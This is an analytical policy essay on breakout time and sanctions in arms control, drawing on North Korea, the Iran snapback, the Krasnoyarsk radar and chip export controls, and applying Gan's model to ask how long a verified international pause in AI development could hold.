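| 14 October 2006 | Security Council resolution 1718 imposes sanctions on arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| 2009–2017 | It carries out five more tests, and the Council repeatedly tightens the sanctions |

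In 1994 the response came in time. North Korea told former US President Jimmy Carter that it would accept a freeze about six weeks after it began unloading the fuel, and extracting the plutonium would have taken months. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, credited sanctions with an important role, but the Security Council had not imposed any. North Korea was responding to the threat of sanctions, the risk of war and the offer of reactors and oil, and nobody can say which mattered most.

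The freeze left the fuel rods in North Korea under IAEA monitoring, so the country's breakout time remained short. North Korea later said that it had extracted the plutonium between mid-January and the end of June 2003. The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, at least three significant quantities. At a steady pace, extracting the first significant quantity would have taken about two months.

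The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but China opposed sanctions and the Council did not act. The sanctions of October 2006 came 45 months after the withdrawal. Detection took no time because North Korea had announced what it was doing, so almost the whole delay was in *C*.

The Security Council imposed sanctions only five days after North Korea tested a bomb. By then nobody could dispute the violation, but sanctions would have had to persuade North Korea to give up a weapon it already had. The United States also had little economic pressure left to apply. As Hufbauer and colleagues point out, its long-standing sanctions had already cut off nearly all trade with North Korea.

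Earlier sanctions might not have worked either. Two months is a very short time to hurt an economy, and China could have kept North Korea supplied. But the case shows that if states wait until after a violation to decide on sanctions, the decision can take many times longer than the breakout.

### How snapback gets around the veto

The negotiators of the Iran deal knew that Russia or China could veto new sanctions, so they arranged for the old ones to return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. According to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council, a party that accuses Iran of significant non-performance first takes the dispute to the deal's joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it. If that fails, the party can notify the Security Council, and the sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.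 If no member proposes a resolution to do that within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.

Under the snapback wording quoted in The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, the Council votes on whether to "continue in effect the terminations" of its earlier sanctions. Russia and China cannot block the sanctions with a veto, because the sanctions return if the Council adopts nothing. The United States, Britain and France can each veto the resolution that would stop them. Snapback therefore lets the accuser use a veto to restore sanctions, whereas Baruch wanted to take away the violator's veto.

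Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Iran begins exceeding the deal's limits |
| February 2021 | Iran stops carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal |
| May 2025 | US intelligence puts Iran's breakout time at probably less than a week |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Iran's nuclear plants |
| 28 August 2025 | The three European governments notify the Security Council |
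| 19 September 2025 | A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted gets 4 votes and needs 9 |
| 26 September 2025 | A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay fails |
| 27 September 2025 | The UN sanctions return |
| 18 October 2025 | The snapback provision would have expired |

The procedure worked as designed. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to Mishra (2025), so the Western governments did not need to use their vetoes.

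Snapback shortened the Council's decision to a month, but it did not require any government to start the process. The Europeans waited about six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and acted seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They had some reason to wait, because snapback could be used only once and would end what remained of the deal. During the 30 days, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections, which it later declared void. The threat of sanctions may therefore have gained more cooperation than the sanctions did.

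Timing was already a problem when the deal was new. If inspectors and the IAEA's Board had needed a month to establish an open breakout, and snapback had taken the full 65 days, sanctions would have had nearly nine months of a one-year breakout left in which to work. Economic sanctions seldom succeed that quickly. By May 2025, snapback's 30-day clock alone was more than four times as long as the estimated breakout time. After the June strikes, nobody outside Iran knew what the breakout time was.

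### Sanctions that two great powers do not recognise

The UN Secretariat treats the UN sanctions on Iran as back in force, but Russia and China say that snapback never took effect and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. In the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, Russia argues that the Western powers lost the right to use snapback through their own violations, including the American withdrawal in 2018. That withdrawal is a serious grievance, but Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal.

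The dispute has severely weakened enforcement. As of September 2026, the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to investigate violations. The Council can appoint the panel only by consensus, according to Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Russia had ended the equivalent panel on North Korea with a veto in March 2024.

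Snapback therefore protected the return of the sanctions but not the means of enforcing them. Britain insists that they still bind every UN member, which matters legally to governments and banks that want to comply. That legal status matters less to Iran if China, its main customer, does not comply. JISS, an Israeli think tank, cites estimates that up to 90% of Iran's crude oil exports go to China. It calculated that Iran's annual oil revenue would be $22.6 billion if exports held steady and prices fell by $5 a barrel, but only $7.3 billion if exports fell by about two-thirds. The outcome would depend largely on Chinese buyers.

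The economic effects of snapback are hard to separate from those of American sanctions and two wars. The rial fell to a record low of about 1.11 million to the dollar the day after the UN sanctions returned. In October 2025 the World Bank forecast that Iran's economy would shrink by 2.8% in 2026, after predicting growth of 0.7% in April, according to Daily Sabah. Axios' *5 ways Iran's economy is wilting under Trump's pressure* (2026) reports that the rial stood at 1.65 million just before the war of 2026 and 2.02 million in late August. It attributes the latest fall largely to the war. The dollar's price in rials rose by about 49% in the five months between snapback and the war, and by 22% in the six months after the war began. Snapback may account for some of the earlier fall in the rial, but damage from the June 2025 strikes and existing American sanctions probably contributed too.

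None of this has brought inspectors back to the bombed sites.

### Penalties agreed in advance and penalties improvised

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its population. Excluding Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, compared with 1.6% for failures. But strong sanctions against a hostile country usually need many participants, and recruiting them takes time. Writing the penalty into the agreement would let governments negotiate participation before anyone cheats.

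The improvised sanctions on North Korea in 2006 took five days, while the prearranged snapback took 30. Governments can improvise quickly when they agree on what happened and what they want, but they did not agree about North Korea until it had tested a bomb. An advance agreement is most useful earlier, when the situation is more ambiguous and a reluctant government could otherwise delay everyone else.

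A penalty written into law may not last. The Glenn Amendment, a US law of 1994, required sanctions against countries such as India and Pakistan if they tested nuclear weapons. Both tested in May 1998, and the sanctions followed. In 1999 Congress let the president waive many of them because they would have blocked American farm exports and other business. If India and Pakistan had expected the waivers, the law would have deterred them less than its text suggested.

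Sanctions also provoke more opposition at home when they cancel existing contracts, as the American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline did in the early 1980s. An export licence could reduce this opposition by stating that it lapses if the buyer's country violates the agreement, so that sellers and buyers know the risk when they sign.

### Taking away something the violator needs

Even a prompt economic sanction takes effect only when the government decides that the economic loss is too great. Denying a violator something it needs for the forbidden work can succeed without changing the government's mind. Pape calls this a strategic embargo and distinguishes it from economic sanctions, which try to coerce a government by reducing its country's wealth. His pessimistic count of how often economic sanctions succeed is therefore weak evidence about whether denial works.

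How quickly a supply embargo works depends on what the violator already has. North Korea had all its fuel rods in 2003, and by 2025 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for several bombs. An embargo at that point could not have stopped either country from producing bomb material. If imposed earlier, while a state is still buying centrifuge parts, the same embargo might delay its programme for years.

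Suppose a secret AI project needs a million chips, has 400,000 and can buy 50,000 a month. It will be ready in a year. If suppliers cut it off after six months, it will have only 700,000 and be unable to finish unless it finds another source or a method that needs fewer chips. Ordinary sanctions would hurt the country's economy, but the project would still finish. If the project needed only the 400,000 chips it already had, an embargo would not delay it.

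### Chip export controls as a sanction

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

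Sanctions can take effect unusually quickly when chips are rented, because the user loses access as soon as the owner closes its account. A company that owns its chips can keep using them after an embargo, possibly for long enough to finish a large training run. For a project that depended on foreign data centres, *E* could be a matter of days. The supplier would still have to know who the real customer was, and a determined government could rent through front companies.

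The first reports suggest that losing access would slow Chinese developers rather than stop them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. The forecast came within weeks of the rule, and the company might have reasons to exaggerate the harm. If the forecast is roughly right, losing access would add about six months to each generation of models. That delay could be valuable to other countries if they had only a few months to respond.

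US controls on chip exports to China do not yet work as a penalty for breaking an agreement, because there is no agreement and China faces the controls whatever it does. To use them as a sanction, the United States would have to offer China access to chips on condition that it kept its commitments, as Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would do for its members.

The main objection to chip controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. They guarantee customers to Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei and give the government a strong reason to subsidise them. Supporters reply that advanced chips require equipment that very few companies can make, so replacing foreign suppliers takes many years. That reply is convincing for a sudden cut-off during a breakout lasting months, but less convincing for controls that stay in place for years, as the American ones have.

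Miller's evidence adds to this concern, because the threat of sanctions worked best on countries that depended on the United States. Each year that China is denied chips gives it more reason to reduce its dependence, which weakens later threats. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when a country complies. For chips, that would mean restoring supply, but Chinese companies that had switched to domestic chips and feared another cut-off would value the offer less.

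A supplier that wants to keep this threat therefore has to keep supplying chips, even though the buyer could use them in a breakout. Renting out computing power avoids part of this problem because the customer stays dependent without building up a stock of chips. That dependence would give a Chinese government a reason to insist on owning its chips if it expected to need computing power in a crisis.

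## Does the warning time last as the technology improves?

An inspection system that is fast enough when governments sign an agreement may be too slow a few years later. Engineers find quicker and cheaper ways to do what the agreement forbids, which shortens the breakout time (*B* in the timing condition). Because the agreement's limits stay the same, members can lose their protection even if they all comply.

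### Smaller enrichment plants

The largest wartime enrichment building at Oak Ridge was about half a mile long. Consultants warned in 1946 that better methods would come, but plants of that size still made it easier to believe that no country could hide the whole route from mine to bomb.

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion uses. To enrich one bomb's worth of uranium in a year, a diffusion plant would draw about 1.4 megawatts, while an efficient centrifuge plant would draw less than 30 kilowatts, roughly as much as two dozen American homes. Iran built its secret plant near Qom inside a mountain, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. By then, a rule that relied on other countries noticing a large plant with a huge power supply would have given far less warning than in 1946.

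A limit on the number of machines also becomes weaker as the machines improve. The 5,060 centrifuges in the Iran deal meant a breakout time of about a year. If each had been five times as productive, the breakout time would have been less than two and a half months. The negotiators avoided this problem by specifying the old model as well as the number. They could instead have capped total separative work, which would cover future models automatically, but inspectors would then have to know how well each new machine performs, and analysts could not fully agree on that even for Iran's oldest type.

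With the better machines, a secret plant would also need only about 1,000 centrifuges, instead of 5,000, to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb in a year. Inspectors monitoring rotor production would therefore have to notice a diversion one-fifth as large.

### Limiting the part that takes longest to build

One remedy is to limit the long-lead item, the component of a forbidden capability that takes longest to build and so gives the earliest warning. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against long-range missiles and limited the large radars that guide interceptor missiles. These radars take years to build, and satellites can watch the construction, whereas a factory can make interceptors fairly quickly and store them out of sight.

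The negotiators could not ban such radars outright, because both countries also needed them to warn of an attack, track satellites and check compliance with treaties. Instead, they allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country and facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles but covers little of the territory that interceptors would have to defend, and an enemy can easily destroy it. Inspectors could therefore judge a radar by where it stood and which way it faced, without having to prove what it was for.

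The Soviet Union broke this rule near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-1983 | US intelligence discovers the half-built radar |
| Autumn 1983 | Washington raises it in the treaty's joint commission; Moscow says it is for tracking satellites |
| October 1985 | Moscow offers to stop building if the United States gives up radars in Greenland and Britain |
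| September 1987 | A US congressional team inspects the site |
| October 1987 | Mikhail Gorbachev announces a halt to construction |
| August 1988 | A review of the treaty ends without a settlement |
| September 1989 | Moscow agrees to dismantle the radar without conditions |
| 23 October 1989 | The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admits the violation |
| May 1990 | Dismantling begins |

Accounts differ on when construction of the radar station stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* gives the date as October 1988, a year after Gorbachev's announcement. The newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reports that dismantling of the 30-storey structure had begun.

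More than six years passed between the discovery of the radar and the Soviet promise to remove it, and it never came into operation. Few other violations have left so much time for a response, but the United States made little use of that time. In July 1988 the national security adviser sent President Reagan *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, with a staff paper on whether to declare a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend the treaty. Officials agreed that the limit on radars was essential because radars take years to build, which gives warning. Most also thought that the work already done had used up some of that warning. But they disagreed about making the declaration, no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and the government had no specific response it wanted to make.

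Washington insisted that Moscow take the radar down, and its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) rejected even a complete construction freeze as insufficient. This position made sense because a freeze preserves the violator's progress. If a radar takes six years to build and the violator stops after four, it can finish in two years whenever it chooses, and only demolition restores the original six-year breakout time.

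Washington was also divided over what the radar could do. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan that its power and its position near missile bases suggested a role in directing a missile defence. The congressional inspectors found a shoddily built structure with fragile windows and no protection against nuclear blast, and its low operating frequency suited early warning better than guiding interceptors. The inspectors' evidence is stronger. The Soviet Union probably chose the site because covering the same gap from the far north-east would have cost much more. The radar still broke the rule about location, so the United States could establish a violation without settling the argument about its purpose.

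This method works only while the chosen component remains slow to build. During the 1970s the Soviet Union tested a modular radar, known in the West as Flat Twin, that crews could assemble on a prepared site in months. The Soviets moved one to Kamchatka in 1975. The treaty banned mobile radars, but the two governments argued over whether Flat Twin counted as mobile. By the late 1980s American designers were planning to replace some radars with infrared sensors, which needed different limits. The treaty provided for a review every five years and a commission to update the rules, but the two sides could not agree on how the treaty applied to new technologies. The United States withdrew in 2002.

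### Why a pause in AI gives less warning each month

The ability to make advanced chips is the slowest part of an AI programme to build from nothing. Barnett (2026) reports in *The Closing Window* that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But a country that already has the chips does not need to wait for a chip factory. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and at least one frontier site took about four months. A country with both chips and data centres could begin a forbidden training run as soon as it decided to.

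The main AI treaty proposals would leave existing data centres running, and some would let companies add chips to serve customers. Gan shows how this could undermine a pause between a leading country and a follower. In this scenario, both countries stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research, until the follower secretly resumes development.

The follower makes progress in two ways, through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. If *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the monthly progress from its own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader, the gap shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month. When research speed is constant, the follower catches a halted leader after

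*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. Learning from the leader is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, because less remains to copy. The last stretch depends on the follower's own research. Catching up with a leader that has stopped can therefore take longer than the follower's original lag.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's estimates and calculated that catching up would take twice as long as the initial lag only if about 80% of the follower's initial progress came from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly.

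During the pause, the gap stays fixed but the supply of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower's capacity for research therefore doubles every year, even while it keeps the agreement. If it starts cheating after a year, it has the same gap to close with twice the research capacity. Its catch-up time falls by less than half, to 8.61 months, because extra chips do not speed up the part of its progress that comes from copying.

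After two years of pause, the catch-up time is 5.74 months. A ten-month deadline for detecting violations would have been adequate on the first day of the pause, but after one year inspectors could meet it and still be more than a month too late.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

More monitoring could make up for a shorter window, but governments will pay only so much for it. Gan works out the limit by assigning a value to each outcome for a country:

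- 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time
- 2.5 if both keep the agreement, before paying for monitoring
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances

Suppose monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* a month against a cheat, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that a breakout escapes detection within the window is *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. A cheat that escapes gets 3.2. A cheat that is found faces a renewed race and gets 1.0. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

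2.5 ≥ 3.2 × *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup> + 1.0 × (1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>)

Rearranging gives *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup> ≤ 1.5/2.2, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Deterrence therefore requires

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

Each country also has to prefer the agreement to a race after paying its share of the monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 for every unit of *m*. Neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if

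*w* ≥ 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring to deter | Gain over racing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

At month 24, with enough funding, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would be better off abandoning the agreement. This is true even though the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same throughout.

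The monitoring that satisfies these conditions is surprisingly weak. At the start of the pause, it would have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet on Gan's values, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed in about two cases out of three. A cautious leader might want to hold that chance to one in ten, which would require about 0.19 findings a month from the first day, more than three times what either country would pay for. The model thus describes an agreement that both sides have reason to keep, but a government afraid of a reckless rival would want more protection.

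### What moves the date

Small changes in the assumptions move the end of the agreement by many months.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
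| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower owes 41% of its initial progress to the leader, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

Shared safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous, and in the example it cuts the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cooperation more valuable, so countries will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. They can then accept a window as short as 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to verify the safety work too, but the research still helps unless this raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%.

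If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36. A breakout begun after that could not succeed before the scheduled restart.

Equal compute is the most worrying case, because a follower six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest acceptable window would fall to 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin. Between countries with equal compute and equal capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead does not matter. The agreement can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive breakout requires as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in its first 12 months, but it cannot hold at all if six months' worth is enough.

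### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan presents the calibration as illustrative, and no evidence establishes the values chosen for survival, control or monitoring. The date of 18.9 months is therefore an example and should not guide the length of a real treaty. The finding that the response window shrinks is better supported, because it assumes only that the follower's research speeds up as its stock of chips grows. In every variation that starts with a response window, the window is shorter after two years.

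The most important assumption is that the leader has lost once the follower overtakes it during the pause. A leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish first, at month 39.6, because a follower that is ahead has nothing to copy and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. This follower's breakout therefore succeeds only if a temporary lead is enough, for example because the follower could use it to cripple the leader's data centres.

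The model also assumes that the leader will respond. With the values above, the leader does better by restarting than by waiting, but Gan also tests a more dangerous case in which a race begun at the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring will deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a restart less dangerous, but in this case the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

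The model assumes that monitoring costs only money and that its findings are always true. Coe and Vaynman object that inspectors also learn things that help an enemy. If they do, countries would accept less monitoring, and an agreement would stop being possible sooner. Better inspection technology could delay that point. Even when the conditions for an agreement hold, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so the model shows when an agreement is possible but cannot predict that governments will make one.

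### How fast the real window is changing

Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, close to Gan's estimate of six. But the response window also depends on how much the follower copies. A follower that copies most of its advances may need twice its lag to catch up with a leader that has halted, while one that relies on its own research may need no longer than the lag. Both would look the same from outside while the leader was still advancing.

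Gan's figure for compute, a doubling every six months, looks high for a long pause because it means fourfold growth every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys rises about 1.3 times a year, so spending on chips would have to triple annually to reach fourfold growth. No industry could sustain that for long. Slower growth would give an agreement more time.

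Improvements in algorithms could shorten the warning time again. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If governments limited training compute to a hundredth of what a dangerous model needs today, that margin would last a little over four years at the slowest rate and about thirteen and a half months at the fastest.

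A treaty could restrict research to slow this down, and Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing past innovations had required and concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Developers can also build on an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one, can also keep a capable model below the limit.

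AI research has recently sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, but considered that share very uncertain.

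Gan's model illustrates what such a change could mean. Research capacity in the model doubles every 12 months, so a follower whose research suddenly ran twice as fast would have the capacity it would otherwise have reached a year later. If the gap and the rate of copying stayed the same, on the first day of the pause it would be 8.61 months from catching a halted leader, and the agreement could hold only until about month 7. Anthropic is a leading company rather than a follower, and faster progress on tests is not the same as faster research. Still, the calculation shows that AI assistance could use up a year's warning even if the follower added no chips.

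METR has also reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. One of its charts shows exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour tidy problems with clear answers. Internal OpenAI data showed the length of real tasks growing much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

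Naam's evidence is a good reason not to convert test results directly into breakout times. But it does not show that the warning time is stable, since both kinds of data show models taking on longer work. Outsiders also have limited ways to settle this. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version of its report, to avoid helping other developers. Governments negotiating a pause would need that kind of evidence, but their rivals would want it too, because it could help their own developers.

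### Keeping the window open

Capping the number of chips addresses the problem in Gan's model most directly. If neither country's compute grew during the pause, a later breakout would be no faster than an early one. But the same chips serve ordinary customers, so a cap would limit useful services as well as research. It would also preserve the leader's advantage in compute, which a follower might refuse to accept. Letting the follower catch up would be fairer but would leave much less time to respond to a breakout, so this conflict would be hard to resolve by negotiation.

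Any cap also depends on knowing where the chips are. Barnett considers losing track of hardware difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments therefore have good reason to start registering chips before they decide whether they want a pause. Waiting until a dangerous model exists would be much worse. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips may run on only a few, and the largest openly available models, at about one terabyte, fit on a single drive.

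Governments could instead lower the training threshold as methods improve. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring and evaluating medium-sized training runs, partly to learn how much progress had occurred despite the restrictions. But lower thresholds soon become intrusive. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> after three years to stay equally strict. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in less than a month, and the draft treaty does not require anyone to register a group that small. The rule would have to cover many more owners, including some whose work had been legal. The consultants of 1946 foresaw that the same difficulty would arise when the line between safe and dangerous activities moved.

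A faster response is cheaper than either of these measures and has a large effect in the example, where each month the leader takes to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. To respond faster, the leader could keep a research team, a training plan and enough chips ready to resume within days. The follower would have grounds to object, because a country ready to restart that quickly is also ready to cheat. Giving the follower's inspectors access to the standby team and its chips would reduce that risk, but it would also show a rival how the leader works.

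Slower copying would also help. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Better security at the leading companies could slow copying somewhat. Publishing all AI research, as *Plan A* proposes, would probably shorten the catch-up time in this model, although it would make secret work easier to compare with known methods.

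The length of the pause also matters, because a breakout cannot succeed if the leader is due to restart before the follower can catch up. In the main example, a 36-month pause has a gap between months 18.9 and 31.8, when monitoring no longer deters a breakout and the restart is far enough away for one to succeed. A pause of about 25 months would have no such gap, because less than seven months would remain when deterrence failed, too little time for the follower to catch up. When it ended, governments could use current evidence to decide whether to renew it, although a second pause would begin with more chips and a shorter window.

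Reviews would have to come much more often than the ABM Treaty's five years. In Gan's example, the window shrinks by nearly two months in the first six months, so a review every six months would be reasonable. The rule for settling disagreements is at least as important. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China initially decide by consensus, so either could block a stricter limit by doing nothing. If the limit instead tightened on an automatic schedule that the parties could suspend only by agreement, a country that wanted to keep the old limit would have to secure that agreement. Snapback reversed the default in a similar way, so that a veto could not keep sanctions off Iran. The schedule would sometimes be too strict, and companies would have to give up work that later proved harmless.
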